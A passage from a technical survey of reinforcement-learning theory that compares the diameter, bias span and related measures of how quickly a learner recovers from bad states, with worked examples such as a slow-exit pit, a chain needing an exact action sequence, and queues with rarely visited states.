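With probability at least 1−δ, the result is between D and 4D. Each state-action pair needs on the order of D² × (S + log(1/δ)) samples, ignoring other logarithmic factors. For the million-step pit with δ = 0.05, the full formulas give about 1.4 × 10^15 samples per pair. At one sample per second, sampling all four pairs would take 180 million years, while the recovery being measured takes 11.6 days on average.

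A learner without a simulator also has to travel to the states it wants to sample. Tuynman and colleagues cite an online procedure that achieves the same accuracy in on the order of D³SA steps. For the pit, that is about 127 billion years, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

These procedures are slow partly because they have to work in every communicating MDP. An agent in the pit could instead time its own recoveries. If one recovery took 11.6 days, the 95% confidence interval for the true average would run from about 3 days to 15 months. Timing ten recoveries would take 116 days on average, lose about 5 million units of reward, and narrow the interval to between 0.6 and 2.1 times the observed average. This is much faster than the general procedures, but it still takes ten times as long as a single recovery. It also can't help an agent decide whether to risk its first fall, because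 the agent has to fall in before it can time a recovery.

Neither check can confirm that a pit is a trap. If the pit has no exit, the most favourable model still includes one, with a probability just low enough that the data can't rule it out. The longest travel time in that model is always about eight times the current guess, so the procedure keeps doubling the guess and never stops. An agent that instead times its own recovery waits forever. After 35 days without getting out, it can conclude with 95% confidence only that the average recovery takes at least 11.6 days.

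## An exit that has to be discovered: quick to use, slow to find

In the pit, every action has the same chance of getting the agent out, so an agent that knows the environment recovers no faster than one that doesn't. Tuynman and colleagues describe an environment where the recovery time depends almost entirely on whether the agent knows the way back. It has S states, s1 to sS, with A actions in each. State s1 gives a reward of 1 whichever action the agent takes, but with a small probability p the agent then falls to s2. To return, it has to take one particular action in s2, which leads to s3, then one particular action in s3, and so on until the last state leads back to s1. Any wrong action sends the agent back to s2, and only s1 gives a reward.

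With A = 4 and S = 11, the agent needs ten correct actions in a row, and there are 4^10 = 1,048,576 possible sequences. An agent that knows the right sequence gets back in ten steps and loses almost one unit of reward at each step, so the bias span is just under 10. An agent that chooses actions at random needs about 1.4 million steps on average. An agent that always takes the same wrong action in even one of the ten states never gets back.

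### Choosing a policy before the first fall

Tuynman and colleagues use this environment to study learners that explore, then stop and recommend a policy. With probability at least 1−δ, the gain of that policy must be within η of the optimal gain. The learner starts in s1 and has no simulator. Their lower bound holds when S and A are at least 4, η is below 1/4 and δ is below 1/16. For any such learner, there is some choice of the correct sequence for which it takes at least a constant times A^(S−1)/η steps on average before stopping, although the span is at most S.

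The proof sets p to 16η/A^(S−1). With η = 0.1 in the example, the agent falls once in 655,360 steps on average. The argument then runs as follows:

1. With a probability of about 37%, the learner has not fallen after 655,360 steps.
2. If it stops by then without having fallen, it has learned nothing about the correct sequence, so its recommendation can't depend on what that sequence is.
3. A policy that chooses partly at random has some chance of playing each sequence straight through, and these chances add up to 1. To be within η of the optimum, it needs a chance of at least 2/A^(S−1) for the correct sequence. No policy can therefore be good enough for more than half of the possible sequences.
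4. For at least one sequence, a learner that stops this early without having fallen is wrong at least half the time, which is more often than δ allows.

The learner must therefore have at least a one-in-eight chance of still running after 655,360 steps, so its average running time is at least about 82,000 steps, or 23 hours at one step per second. Increasing the number of states from 11 to 21 only doubles the span, but it raises this bound to 86 billion steps, or 2,700 years.

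### The wait for a fall and the search for the exit

A learner that has fallen can find the exit without searching through the million sequences, because it can see which state it is in. If an action takes it from s2 to s3, it knows that this action is correct and only has to work out the next one. At worst, it tries three wrong actions in each of the ten states and retraces its steps after each mistake, which takes 175 steps. If it tries the actions in random order, it needs about 93 steps on average.

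Nearly all of the delay in the theorem is therefore the wait for the first fall. If the agent fell more often, the learner would discover the exit sooner, so the proof has to make falls extremely rare. This is also why the diameter is exponential in S. The slowest trip goes from s1 to s11, and it takes 655,360 steps to fall and nine more to reach s11. The table compares this environment with one where the agent falls once in 100 steps:

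| | One fall in 655,360 steps | One fall in 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Diameter | 655,369 | 109 |
| One-way diameter | 10 | 10 |
| Bias span | just under 10 | 9.1 |
| Return by an agent that knows the way | 10 steps | 10 steps |
| First return by a learner that sees its state | up to 175 steps | up to 175 steps |
| Return by random choices | 1.4 million steps | 1.4 million steps |

As in the pit with one working action among a thousand, the one-way diameter and the bias span assume that the agent already knows the way out. The diameter also includes the wait for a fall, but none of the three includes the time needed to learn the way out. That time depends on the number of actions and on what the agent can observe. If the ten states looked identical, the agent couldn't tell whether it was making progress, and choosing actions at random might be the best it could do on its first fall. Once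 the reward returned, it could remember its last ten actions and repeat them to recover from every later fall in ten steps.

With a simulator, the learner doesn't have to wait for a fall or search for the way back, since one sample of each of the 40 actions in s2 to s11 reveals the whole route. But a guarantee can still depend on the diameter. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* analyses a simple method that estimates the environment from samples and then solves the estimated model directly. The method doesn't need to know the span, but its error bound contains the diameter instead.

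### Low regret without a good policy

The theorem is stated in terms of a policy's gain. Over an endless future every agent eventually falls, so a policy that can't recover has a gain of zero even if it starts in s1. Over a limited time, however, an agent may do well without ever learning the exit. In a run of 65,536 steps, or 18 hours, it has a 90% chance of not falling. An agent that can't recover would lose only about 5% of its reward on average. Over 76 days, a hundred times as long, it would lose about 90%.

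An agent that keeps learning does even better, because it finds the exit on its first fall and acts optimally from then on. Finding the exit adds at most 165 steps to the ten it would have needed anyway, so its expected regret is at most about 165, however long it runs. With δ = 0.05 and one step per second, UCRL2's regret bound for this environment would be vacuous for about 360 billion years, because the bound depends on the diameter.

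A learner can also have low regret while following a poor policy. In another example from Tuynman and colleagues, the agent moves between two states at rates it can't influence, and chooses only which of them to collect rewards in. Suppose it starts in state 1, and each stay lasts a million steps on average in state 1 and two million in state 2. In the long run it spends two thirds of its time in state 2, so collecting there has a gain of 2/3, compared with 1/3 for collecting in state 1. But over the first million steps, collecting in state 1 earns 0.68 per step on average, and collecting in state 2 earns 0.32. The policy with the higher gain takes about 2.6 million steps to catch up in total reward. A learner with low regret may therefore follow the policy with the lower gain for a very long time, and its regret doesn't show when its policy has become good in the long run.

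### Data that never include a recovery

A learner that has only recorded data faces a similar problem if the data come mostly from the good region. *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL* (Zurek, Zamir and Chen, 2025) gives an example with two states, where state 1 has reward 1 and state 2 has reward 0. In each state, "stay" keeps the agent in place and "leave" occasionally moves it to the other state. Suppose "leave" succeeds with probability one in a million from state 1 and one in a thousand from state 2, and the data contain a million samples of each action in state 1 and a thousand of each in state 2.

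There is about a 14% chance that the data include no move in either direction, in which case the learner can't tell "stay" from "leave". Wrongly choosing "leave" in state 1 does little harm if the learner also chooses "leave" in state 2, because it then spends only about 0.1% of its time in state 2. But if it chooses "stay" in state 2, its gain is zero. More data from state 1 would be enough in this environment, but for any amount of such data there is another environment where the fall is even rarer.

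The data needed from outside the good region are limited, though. Zurek and colleagues define the hitting radius of a policy as the longest expected time it needs to reach one central state, chosen to make this time as short as possible. For each state, their method needs a number of samples of the best action that grows with the square of this radius. It also needs further samples from the states that the best policy keeps visiting, and only this second requirement grows with the desired accuracy. In the exact-sequence environment the radius is 10, so on the order of 100 recorded uses of each correct action would be enough to learn the way back, ignoring constants and logarithms. An agent without such records would wait 655,360 steps on average to see the first one.

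### Recovery as a shortest path problem

After a fall, the agent has to reach a good state while losing as little reward as possible. This is a stochastic shortest path problem, in which each action has a cost between 0 and 1, an episode ends when the agent reaches a goal state, and the agent tries to minimize the expected total cost. To model recovery, we can make the good state the goal, count each fall as the start of a new episode, and set the cost of a step to the optimal gain minus the reward at that step. The theory rules out traps by assuming that at least one policy is "proper", meaning that it reaches the goal with probability 1 from every state.

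Chen, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2022), in *Reaching Goals is Hard*, compare three measures of such a problem, each taken from the worst starting state:

- B⋆, the expected cost of the cheapest policy
- D_goal, the expected time the fastest policy takes to reach the goal
- T⋆, the expected time the cheapest policy takes to reach the goal

If c_min is the lowest cost of any step, then

B⋆ ≤ D_goal ≤ T⋆ ≤ B⋆/c_min

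The first inequality holds because no step costs more than 1, and the second because no policy is faster than the fastest. The third holds because every step of the cheapest policy costs at least c_min.

Suppose a pit has two exits. Each step of climbing costs 1 and succeeds with probability 1/100, while each step of walking round costs 0.001 and succeeds with probability 1/10,000. On average, climbing takes 100 steps and costs 100, while walking takes 10,000 steps and costs 10. So B⋆ is 10, D_goal is 100 and T⋆ is 10,000. An agent that minimizes lost reward therefore stays in the pit 100 times longer on average than it has to.

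If the goal is the best state, D_goal is the one-way diameter. If the costs also represent lost reward, B⋆ is the bias span. In the exact-sequence environment, all three measures are about 10.

### Bounds based on cost

Regret in a shortest path problem is the learner's total cost over K episodes, minus K times the expected cost of the best policy. It therefore measures the extra cost of not knowing the way and excludes the unavoidable cost of each recovery. An early bound grew with D_goal^(3/2)·S·√(AK/c_min), so it was very weak when recovery was slow or some steps had almost no cost. In *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path*, Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) replaced the main term with B⋆S√(AK) and proved that no learner can do better than a constant times B⋆√(SAK) in the worst case.

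Two groups closed the remaining gap of √S at about the same time. One was Cohen, Mansour and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Regret for Stochastic Shortest Path*. The other was Tarbouriech, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Shortest Path*, whose algorithm doesn't need to know B⋆ or T⋆. If it does know B⋆ and all costs are positive, its regret is at most about

B⋆√(SAK) + B⋆S²A

up to constants and logarithms. For the exact-sequence environment, with ten states besides the goal, this is 63√K + 4,000. The theory therefore puts the cost of learning the way back at a few thousand units, while the learner that searches state by state loses at most 165. Neither figure depends on how rarely the agent falls. If the learner doesn't know B⋆, however, the second term in the bound of Tarbouriech and colleagues becomes B⋆³S³A, or 4 million.

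Xu, Wei and Chen (2026), in *OPSRL-SSP*, proved the same bound for a different learner, which draws several random models that fit its data and plans with the most favourable outcomes among them. Earlier methods of this kind had a bound larger by a factor of √S. The new algorithm still needs an upper limit on B⋆.

Chen and colleagues proved that when some steps may have zero cost, a learner without prior knowledge can't avoid a worst-case dependence on the time T⋆. Their example is a state where one action reaches the goal at a cost of 1/2, while another, waiting, costs nothing and appears to leave the learner in the same state. After waiting n steps without any change, the learner still can't rule out a chance of about 1/n per step that waiting leads either to the goal at no cost or to a state from which reaching the goal costs 1. Waiting is best in the first case, but leaving at once is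 best in the second. The learner can't determine which action is better from any finite number of samples, even with a simulator.

If every step costs at least c_min, a learner with a simulator can find a policy within η of the best, but in the worst case it needs on the order of SA·B⋆³/(c_min·η²) samples. The minimum cost matters even when the lowest-cost exit is quick, because the learner has to rule out slower exits that might have a lower total cost.

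Bounds based on time can be as uninformative here as bounds based on the diameter. *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (2026) tested an older formula for how much worse a route can be than the best one. The formula multiplies errors by the expected time to reach the goal. At realistic rates of slipping off course, the bound was vacuous, even though one planning method in the experiments lost nothing.

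### Paying a fixed price to get out

The exact-sequence environment is adapted from a shortest path problem by Chen and colleagues. In that problem, the first action nearly always reaches the goal at a cost of 1, but occasionally leads into a chain of N states with one correct action each. With A = 4 actions, N = 10 and a permitted error of η = 0.1, one episode in 2.6 million enters the chain. A policy that acts at random there incurs a cost of about 1.4 million, which adds 0.53 to the average cost per episode, more than five times the permitted error. Without a simulator, a learner that has to recommend a policy therefore needs at least a constant times A^N/η steps, where N can be as large as the smaller of B⋆ and S−3.

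The much smaller regret bounds still hold in this environment, because they apply to a learner that goes on adapting after it falls.

Chen and colleagues also show that if the agent can go straight to the goal from any state at a fixed cost J, the exponential term in the lower bound becomes J/η. If J is 1,000 in the example, this term is 10,000 instead of about 10 million. An optimistic learner would never choose this exit, because it always estimates that another route has a lower cost. Their algorithm therefore makes the learner take the exit when it has spent too long in an episode, or when it has just doubled its data on some action and needs to update its policy.

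The guarantee for this algorithm is still weak. It requires all costs to be positive and includes a term of B⋆J⁴S²A²/(c_min³·η). With 13 states, five actions including the paid exit, and ordinary costs of 1, this term is about 4 × 10^17, far more than the exponential figure of 10 million that the algorithm was meant to improve on. Ignoring constants, the exponential figure becomes larger than this term only when the chain has about 30 states. Chen and colleagues leave open how far the dependence on J can be reduced.

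## A queue with an enormous diameter and quick recovery

In many queues, the slowest trip is the way into a bad state, not the way out as in the pit, and an agent that never makes the trip has nothing to recover from. *Reinforcement Learning in a Birth and Death Process* (Anselmi, Gaujal and Rebuffi, 2023) studies a queue of this kind. The queue's diameter is enormous even with 20 states, yet the main term of the paper's regret bound depends on neither the diameter nor the number of states.

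### A buffer that almost never fills

Jobs arrive at random at a processor and wait in a buffer with S−1 places. The state is the number of jobs present, and the arrival rate is proportional to the number of free places. Each job has a random deadline, and if the processor misses it, the job leaves and the controller incurs a fixed penalty. The controller chooses the processor's speed, and higher speeds use more energy. It has to learn the best speed for each queue length without knowing how often jobs arrive or how long they can wait.

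Suppose the buffer has 19 places, so S is 20. An empty queue receives one job per second on average, an unserved job leaves after one second on average, and the processor either is off or completes one job per second. Anselmi and colleagues' method turns this into an MDP with about 21 steps per second. While the processor is off, the 19 places fill and empty independently, and each holds a job a twentieth of the time. The buffer is therefore full for a fraction (1/20)^19, or about 2 × 10^(−25), of the time.

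The buffer fills fastest when the processor stays off. Even then, filling it from empty takes about 6 × 10^24 steps on average, or 9 quadrillion years, and more than 99% of that time is spent waiting to go from 18 jobs to 19. This trip from empty to full determines the diameter D, which Anselmi and colleagues prove is at least of order S^(S−2), or about 3 × 10^23 for S = 20.

The queue recovers quickly from a full buffer. It usually loses a job at the next step, because 19 deadlines are running at once. By a formula in the same paper, the buffer empties completely in fewer than 200 steps on average, even if the processor stays off. Starting with a full buffer also loses little reward, since each extra job leads to at most one extra missed deadline. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bias span is at most 19. In the pit, by contrast, the span is half the diameter.

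### Why rare states add little regret

Anselmi and colleagues analysed a version of UCRL2 that knows which moves between states are possible but not how likely they are. Its expected regret is at most

19√(E₂·A·T·log(2AT)) + a second term that grows more slowly with T

E₂ is the product of two factors. The first is the average of s(s−1), where s is the number of jobs in a queue whose processor is always off, with any value below 1 counted as 1. The second is a weighted sum of the squares of the largest changes in bias that one more job can cause, with less weight on longer queues. Both factors stay bounded as S increases, and neither contains D.

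The argument for the main term has three steps:

1. Compare the learner's queue with a reference queue that has the same arrivals and deadlines but whose processor is always off. A running processor can only remove jobs, so the learner's queue is never the longer of the two. Whatever the learner does, it therefore sees long queues no more often on average than the reference queue does. In the example, the reference queue has ten or more jobs in about six steps out of a billion.
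2. As in UCRL2's original proof, a state that the learner visits N times adds regret in proportion to √N. If the learner spread its T steps evenly over all states, these contributions would add up to √(ST). With the reference queue's visits, they add up to about 2.05√T for 20 states and 2.10√T for 1,000.
3. Each contribution is multiplied by the reward at stake when the learner mispredicts the next state. The original proof uses D for this. In the queue, the next state is at most one job away, so the difference in bias between neighbouring states is enough. Two queues that start one job apart become identical by the time the longer one is empty, which limits this difference to a constant times 1 + log(s).

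E₂ can still be large in a busy queue, because its upper bound contains e^(2λ/μ), where λ is the arrival rate and 1/μ is the average time a job can wait. In the example, the bound on √E₂ is about 30 times the highest reward per step. If jobs arrived ten times as fast, the bound would be about 1.7 million times that reward.

### What the proof needs from the queue

The proof relies on three structural facts. First, the number of jobs changes by at most one per step, which makes the queue a birth-and-death process. If a single action could fill the buffer, the learner might visit the full state often, and a wrong prediction could be off by the whole span. Second, there is a reference policy whose queue is always at least as long as the learner's. Without one, there would be no advance bound on how often the learner visits each state, and the sum in the second step could grow like √S. Third,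 the bias changes little from one state to the next. Otherwise, even rare mistakes could add a lot of regret.

The pit satisfies only the first of these conditions, and only because it has two states. The policy that visits P most often tests whenever the agent is in G. That policy spends nearly all its time in P, so comparing the learner with it doesn't show that visits to P are rare. The bias also differs by 500,000 between G and P.

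This is consistent with the lower bound of order √(DSAT), which comes from one especially hard MDP. The learner has to keep making slow trips in that MDP, whereas the slow trip in the queue leads to a state that a good policy has no reason to visit. The lower bound also applies only when T is at least DSA, which is 2 × 10^26 steps in the example.

### The diameter returns in the second term

The second term of the bound is

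97·r_max·D²·S·A·max(Q, T^(1/4))·log²(2AT)

where r_max is the highest reward per step. Q is roughly the square of 10D/m, and m is the share of time the buffer would be full if the processor always ran at top speed. In the example, m is about 1.5 × 10^(−26) and Q is about 7 × 10^105. The main term alone would fall below the trivial bound after about 11 million steps, but the two terms together are vacuous for about 10^164 steps. UCRL2's original bound, which contains D openly, becomes informative after 4 × 10^57.

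Anselmi and colleagues acknowledge that the second term is very large but see value in the new method of proof. The term arises because UCRL2 plans with the most favourable plausible model, whose bias can be far from the true bias as long as even one state is poorly known. The proof controls this difference only once the learner has visited every state many times, including the one where the buffer is full. The difficulty of visiting rare states therefore counts fully in the second term, though not in the main one.

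This term may also reflect a real problem with how UCRL2 explores. If UCRL2 has almost no data on a queue of ten jobs, the data can't rule out that the queue would stay at that length and earn the highest reward. Testing this means keeping the processor off, which is a poor policy if missed deadlines carry a large penalty. UCRL explored in the same wasteful way in the tests of SCAL.

Bounds based on the span are more useful for this queue over a realistic lifetime. For a span of 19, Zamir and colleagues' formula for FOCUS gives a burn-in of about 6 million steps when the learner doesn't know the span, ignoring constants and logarithms.

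### Learning what all states have in common

A learner can avoid the problem of rare states if it can learn about them from observations in common states. *Reinforcement Learning and Regret Bounds for Admission Control* (Weber, Bušić and Zhu, 2024) applies this idea to a queue where the controller accepts or rejects each arriving job. Jobs belong to m classes with different rewards, and accepted jobs incur a cost while they wait. The controller knows the rewards, the costs and the speed of its servers, so it has to learn only how often each class arrives, and it can learn this from every arrival, however long the queue is.

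The diameter of this queue grows exponentially with the number of waiting places, but it does not appear in the regret bound. For a queue with room for S jobs, the bound is of order √(mT·log T) + S·log T. In one queue that Weber and colleagues tested, with room for 20 jobs and about two arrivals per unit of time, the full formula becomes informative after roughly 70 million units of time, which is still long but no longer astronomical.

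The paper compared its algorithm with four general-purpose learners, including UCRL2, in queues with room for 20 or 50 jobs. Over 100 runs, its algorithm had the lowest regret except during an early period in one setting, and its advantage grew with queue size. Every learner with a known regret bound, including UCRL2, had far less regret than its bound allowed.

In *Learning Optimal Admission Control in Partially Observable Queueing Networks*, Anselmi, Gaujal and Rebuffi (2023) extended the birth-and-death method to a network of queues where the controller sees only jobs entering and leaving. They analyse the whole network as a single queue with an equivalent service rate. The main term of their regret bound is of order √(ST) for networks in which jobs never return to an earlier queue, where S is now the maximum number of jobs the network can hold. But D² remains in the second term, so the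 bound has the same weakness as the single-queue one.

### The local diameter

Another approach is to measure only the travel times near each state. Bourel, Maillard and Talebi (2020), in *Tightening Exploration in Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning*, define the local diameter D_s of a state s by looking at all the states that can directly follow s. D_s is the longest expected time the fastest policy needs to travel from one of these to another. Their algorithm, UCRL3, has regret of order

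(D + √(Σ max(D_s²·L, 1)))·√(T·log(T/δ))

where the sum runs over all pairs of a state and an action. L measures how uncertain the next state is and is zero if the action always leads to the same place.

In RiverSwim, the chain of states with a current, lengthening the chain from 6 states to 100 raises the diameter D from 14.7 to 328, while the largest local diameter stays at about 6.7. Ignoring constants and the factor that depends on T, UCRL2's bound for 100 states is 46,394 and UCRL3's is 408, most of which is D. UCRL3's full bound also has a lower-order term that multiplies D by T^(1/3), and for the 100-state chain this term alone exceeds T for nearly 3 billion steps.

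UCRL3 had lower regret than UCRL2 and two of its variants in RiverSwim, two grid worlds and a random MDP with 100 states. UCRL3's burn-in was about a tenth of UCRL2's. Part of the improvement comes from narrower margins of error, and part from ignoring possible next states the learner has never observed, unless they could make a large difference to its plan.

The local diameter doesn't help with the pit. The next state after G can be either G or P, and the trip from P to G takes 1/ε steps, so the local diameter at G is 1/ε even if the agent always stays in G.

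| | Million-step pit | Queue with 20 states |
|---|---|---|
| Diameter | 1,000,000 | 6 × 10^24 |
| Slowest trip | P to G | empty to full |
| Time for the reverse trip | 1 step | under 200 steps |
| Local diameter at the good or empty state | 1,000,000 | 21 |
| Largest local diameter | 1,000,000 | 6 × 10^24 |
| Bias span | 500,000 | at most 19 |

In the queue, the local diameter is small where the learner spends its time, but UCRL3's bound gives every state equal weight, however rarely the learner visits it. Near the full buffer, the local diameter is almost as large as D, so using it in place of D hardly improves the bound for those states. Bourel and colleagues note that the local and global diameters coincide in the hard MDP used to prove the lower bound, so UCRL3's bound doesn't contradict the lower bound.

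### The variance of the bias

Talebi and Maillard (2018), in *Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Undiscounted Reinforcement Learning in MDPs*, use reward instead of travel time. For each state and action, they calculate the variance V of the next state's bias, much as FOCUS's bound does for each step the learner takes. V is small if all the possible next states are about equally good. They proved that KL-UCRL, a relative of UCRL2 with differently shaped margins of error, has regret of order

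(√(S·ΣV) + D)·√(T·log(log(T)/δ))

in ergodic MDPs, where every policy keeps visiting every state. In a slightly modified RiverSwim, going from 6 states to 100 raises the span from 6.3 to 140.6, but the largest variance stays at 0.63. A swimmer's position matters a great deal over the whole river and very little from one step to the next.

The queue is similar. Neighbouring states differ little in bias, and the separate D term makes the bound enormous. This term accounts for bad luck. Even with an accurate model, the learner can move to worse states than expected several times in a row, and a high-probability guarantee has to allow for such a run. Talebi and Maillard's proof bounds the effect of each surprise by D and the total by about D√T. Anselmi and colleagues avoid this term by bounding only the expected regret, in which good and bad luck cancel out.

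An agent that always stays in G never visits P, so the pit isn't ergodic and the theorem doesn't cover it. If the theorem did apply, the variance term would contribute only about 1,000, but D would still contribute a million.

### Measuring recovery by the length of the queue

More recent work often measures a learner by its queue instead of by the diameter. *Finite-Time Minimax Bounds and an Optimal Lyapunov Policy in Queueing Control* (2025) compares the total queue length with an empty queue, so its measure includes waiting that no policy could avoid. *Learning to Route and Schedule LLMs from User Retrials* (2026) defines regret as the expected difference between the learner's queue and the optimal policy's queue at a given moment. Its analysis uses a series of hypothetical queues in which the learner makes the first i decisions and the optimal policy makes the rest. The difference between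 two successive queues is the part of the current backlog caused by a single earlier decision. This measures recovery directly, because a mistake stops adding to regret once the extra jobs it caused have left the queue.

Such a proof still has to bound the number of mistakes. *Queue Length Regret Bounds for Contextual Queueing Bandits* (2026) does this by separating good rounds from bad ones, allowing the queue to grow faster in bad rounds, and bounding the number of bad rounds.

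Some related systems don't have a huge diameter. *Reinforcement Learning in MDPs with Information-Ordered Policies* (2025) studies an inventory where customers may return goods, and shows that the travel time between any two states grows at most roughly as the square of the maximum stock.

Other measures ignore recovery. In *Learning in Strategic Queuing with Geometric Recharge* (2026), regret compares the learner's reward at each step with what another action would have earned at that step, and ignores any effect on later states. By this measure, an agent in the pit example has zero regret however long it takes to get out, because every action in a given state gives the same immediate reward.

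## Environments without known states: what recovery means for a general agent

UCRL2 and its successors can detect a return to a state, and the diameter is a travel time between states. An agent in a sufficiently complex environment has no states it can recognize in this way. *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (Dong, Van Roy and Zhou, 2021) gives the example of an agent that uses the World Wide Web through a computer terminal. Its actions are keystrokes and mouse movements, and it observes only the pixels on the screen.

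Such an agent can rely only on its history, the record of its past actions and observations. If we treat each history as a state, no state ever recurs, because the record grows at every step. Every environment then has an infinite diameter, even the two workshops. We could instead use the underlying states of the Web, but there are effectively infinitely many, the agent can't observe them, and many will never occur again.

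Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, argue that an agent doesn't need to return to exactly the same state to recover, as long as it can earn high rewards again.

### Value-stable environments

Ryabko and Hutter call an environment recoverable if, after any finite sequence of actions, some policy can still bring the average reward as close as we like to the best possible level, again and again. This rules out traps but allows recovery to take any length of time, so they add a stricter condition. Suppose that person A has taken k possibly bad actions and then learns exactly how the environment works, while person B has acted optimally from the start. The environment is value-stable if A can act so that, over the next n steps, A earns less than B by at most

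d(k) + ηn

except with a probability of at most φ(n). The tolerance η can be any positive number. For each η, d(k)/k must shrink to zero as k grows, and φ(1) + φ(2) + φ(3) + … must be finite. The condition limits the reward that A loses through past mistakes and doesn't mention states or travel times.

Ryabko and Hutter prove that for any countable list of value-stable environments, a single policy achieves the optimal long-run average reward in all of them. The policy acts as if the true environment were the first one on the list that fits its experience. It occasionally tests a later environment in which a higher average is possible, and it drops any environment that its experience contradicts. In a value-stable environment, an agent that has taken k arbitrary steps can still catch up with one that acted optimally from the start, except for a loss that is small compared with k. The tests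 therefore reduce the total reward by a vanishing share.

The pit is value-stable for every ε above zero, as is any finite MDP in which some policy keeps visiting every state. We can set d(k) to zero, because φ then accounts for the slow exit. With η = 0.01, an agent in the pit exceeds its allowance only if it is still there after 0.02n steps, which happens with probability about e^(−0.02εn). For the million-step pit, this probability falls to 5% when n is 150 million, or almost five years at one step per second. For a billion-step pit, reaching 5% takes almost 5,000 years. Both pits satisfy the definition because both sums are finite.

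Value-stability excludes some environments with much faster recoveries. In a simplified version of one of Ryabko and Hutter's examples, an agent moves along an endless corridor, one room per step, and only the first room gives a reward. An agent that has walked 1,000 steps away can return in 1,000 steps. The corridor is therefore recoverable, but it is not value-stable because the loss from k bad steps is proportional to k. The definition compares the loss with the agent's age, so any fixed delay eventually counts as short.

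Ryabko and Hutter also show why a loss proportional to k is too much to allow. In their example, action a always gives a reward of 1, and action b at first gives 0. In some environments b starts to give 2, but only once the agent has chosen a at least s times and has chosen b more times in a row than it has chosen a in total. The number s differs between environments, and in one further environment b always gives 0. After a million choices of a, the agent needs more than a million b's in a row to find out whether b will start to give 2. If it keeps running such tests, its average reward repeatedly falls to 1/2 or below in the environment where b always gives 0, although always choosing a would give 1. If it stops testing, it misses the reward of 2 in some other environment.

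### Recoverability with a growing horizon

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) defines recoverability in terms of discounted reward. The value of a history is the weighted average of the rewards still to come, with less weight on later ones. Suppose one agent follows the worst possible policy until step t, another follows the optimal policy, and both act optimally from then on. The environment is recoverable if the difference between their expected values shrinks to zero as t grows.

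Their learner uses Thompson sampling. It starts with a countable list of possible environments and a probability for each. It draws one at random according to these probabilities and follows the best policy for that environment for about one planning horizon, which is the number of future steps that matter under the discounting. It then updates the probabilities and draws again. Leike and colleagues prove that its regret is sublinear if the environment is recoverable and the discounting meets some mild conditions, including that the planning horizon grows more slowly than the time step t.

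Whether the pit satisfies the assumption depends on the discounting. With a fixed discount factor, a fall at step one billion removes the same share of the agent's value as a fall at step one. Because this loss never shrinks, the pit violates the assumption even if the agent always gets out after a single step. If the horizon grows without limit, the pit satisfies the assumption no matter how long the agent takes to get out.

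Leike and colleagues suggest giving the reward at step t a weight of e^(−√t)/√t, which makes the horizon about 2√t steps. At one step per second, an agent that has run for 11.6 days has a horizon of about 33 minutes. The horizon reaches a million steps after about 7,900 years, and falling into the million-step pit at that point still destroys half of the agent's value. The pit satisfies the assumption anyway, because only the limit matters.

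Leike and colleagues give no rate at which regret per step must fall, and no single rate could hold for all recoverable environments. One counterexample is a list that contains, for each of ε = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the pit and its twin, in which P gives a reward of 1. For any T, some pair on the list has a recovery time far longer than T, and every learner then loses nearly T/4 or more in at least one of the two. Regret per step still falls to zero in each environment, but there is no time by which it is small in all of them. The same list rules out a common rate for Ryabko and Hutter's theorem. Leike and colleagues would prefer finite guarantees but think they are probably impossible in such a general setting without further assumptions.

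### Reward averaging time

Dong and colleagues give a rate, but they measure the learner against a different benchmark. They define the reward averaging time of a policy as the smallest number τ such that, after any history and for any number of steps T, the policy's expected average reward over the next T steps is within τ/T of its long-run average. Equivalently, its expected total reward over those T steps is within τ of T times its long-run average.

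The worst history for the policy of staying in G is one that ends in the pit. By the loss formula for a single fall, the policy then falls behind by up to 1/(2ε), so its averaging time is 500,000 in the million-step pit. This equals the bias span, and Dong and colleagues note that the two measures are essentially equivalent for an optimal policy.

The policy of always testing has a much shorter averaging time. It spends nearly all its time in the pit and receives a reward of 1/2 about once every million steps, so its long-run average is about 0.0000005. Starting in G puts it ahead by one such reward, and starting in P makes almost no difference. Its averaging time is therefore just under 1/2.

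Dong and colleagues' learner sorts histories into S classes, called agent states, and chooses among A actions. For each pair of an agent state and an action, it keeps an estimate of the discounted reward to come, with a bonus for pairs it has rarely tried. For any policy with averaging time τ, its regret relative to that policy's long-run average is at most

(120√(SA·log(2T²)) + 5τ)·T^(4/5) + 3ΔT + (54SA + 18·log(T))·T^(1/5) + 2τ⁵

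The number of states in the environment doesn't appear in the bound. The distortion, Δ, is the largest difference in an action's value between two histories that the learner puts in the same class. If Δ is zero, the learner needs on the order of τ⁵ steps to come close to the best policy with averaging time τ.

In the pit, the learner can tell G from P, so Δ is zero. The bound on regret relative to staying in G falls below T after about 10^32 steps, 250 trillion times as long as UCRL2's bound takes. It takes this long because the learner plans at most t^(1/5) steps ahead at step t, which is 32 steps after a year and about 2,000 after a billion years. Dong and colleagues suspect that this can be improved, but they conjecture that in some environments any learner needs time of order τ³, where τ is the averaging time. In the pit, τ³ steps would take about four billion years.

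The paper's own example is a small pit that the learner can't see. A service station charges each customer $1. Fast service takes one step and costs 50 cents, while slow service is free but has a 50% chance of finishing at each step. If any of the last dozen customers waited more than one step, the chance of a new arrival drops from 100% to about 10% per step. An agent that switches to fast service after one slow customer therefore needs about 120 steps to restore its reputation and loses about $54 in profit.

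The learner's agent state records only whether a customer is present. In simulations it still learned to use fast service, while two simpler agents never moved away from slow service. This run used smoother, hand-tuned schedules for the horizon and the bonus, and learning took far longer with the schedules from the theorem.

The theorem doesn't explain the success. Two histories with a customer present can differ by about $54 in value, depending on the station's reputation, so Δ is about 54 and the term 3ΔT alone far exceeds any possible loss. A slow recovery that the agent state doesn't capture therefore still loosens the bound, by increasing the distortion Δ. If an agent in the million-step pit couldn't tell G from P, Δ would be about 500,000.

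### A promise that an agent can keep inside the pit

A learner that only has to match policies with an averaging time below 1/2 can spend its whole life in the pit. It can even earn nothing at all, because always testing earns only 0.0000005 more per step. For larger values of τ, we can consider policies that test with some fixed probability whenever they are in G. Testing less often raises the long-run average, but it also lengthens the averaging time:

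| Longest averaging time allowed (τ) | Best long-run average reward | Time for τ⁵ steps, at one per second |
|---|---|---|
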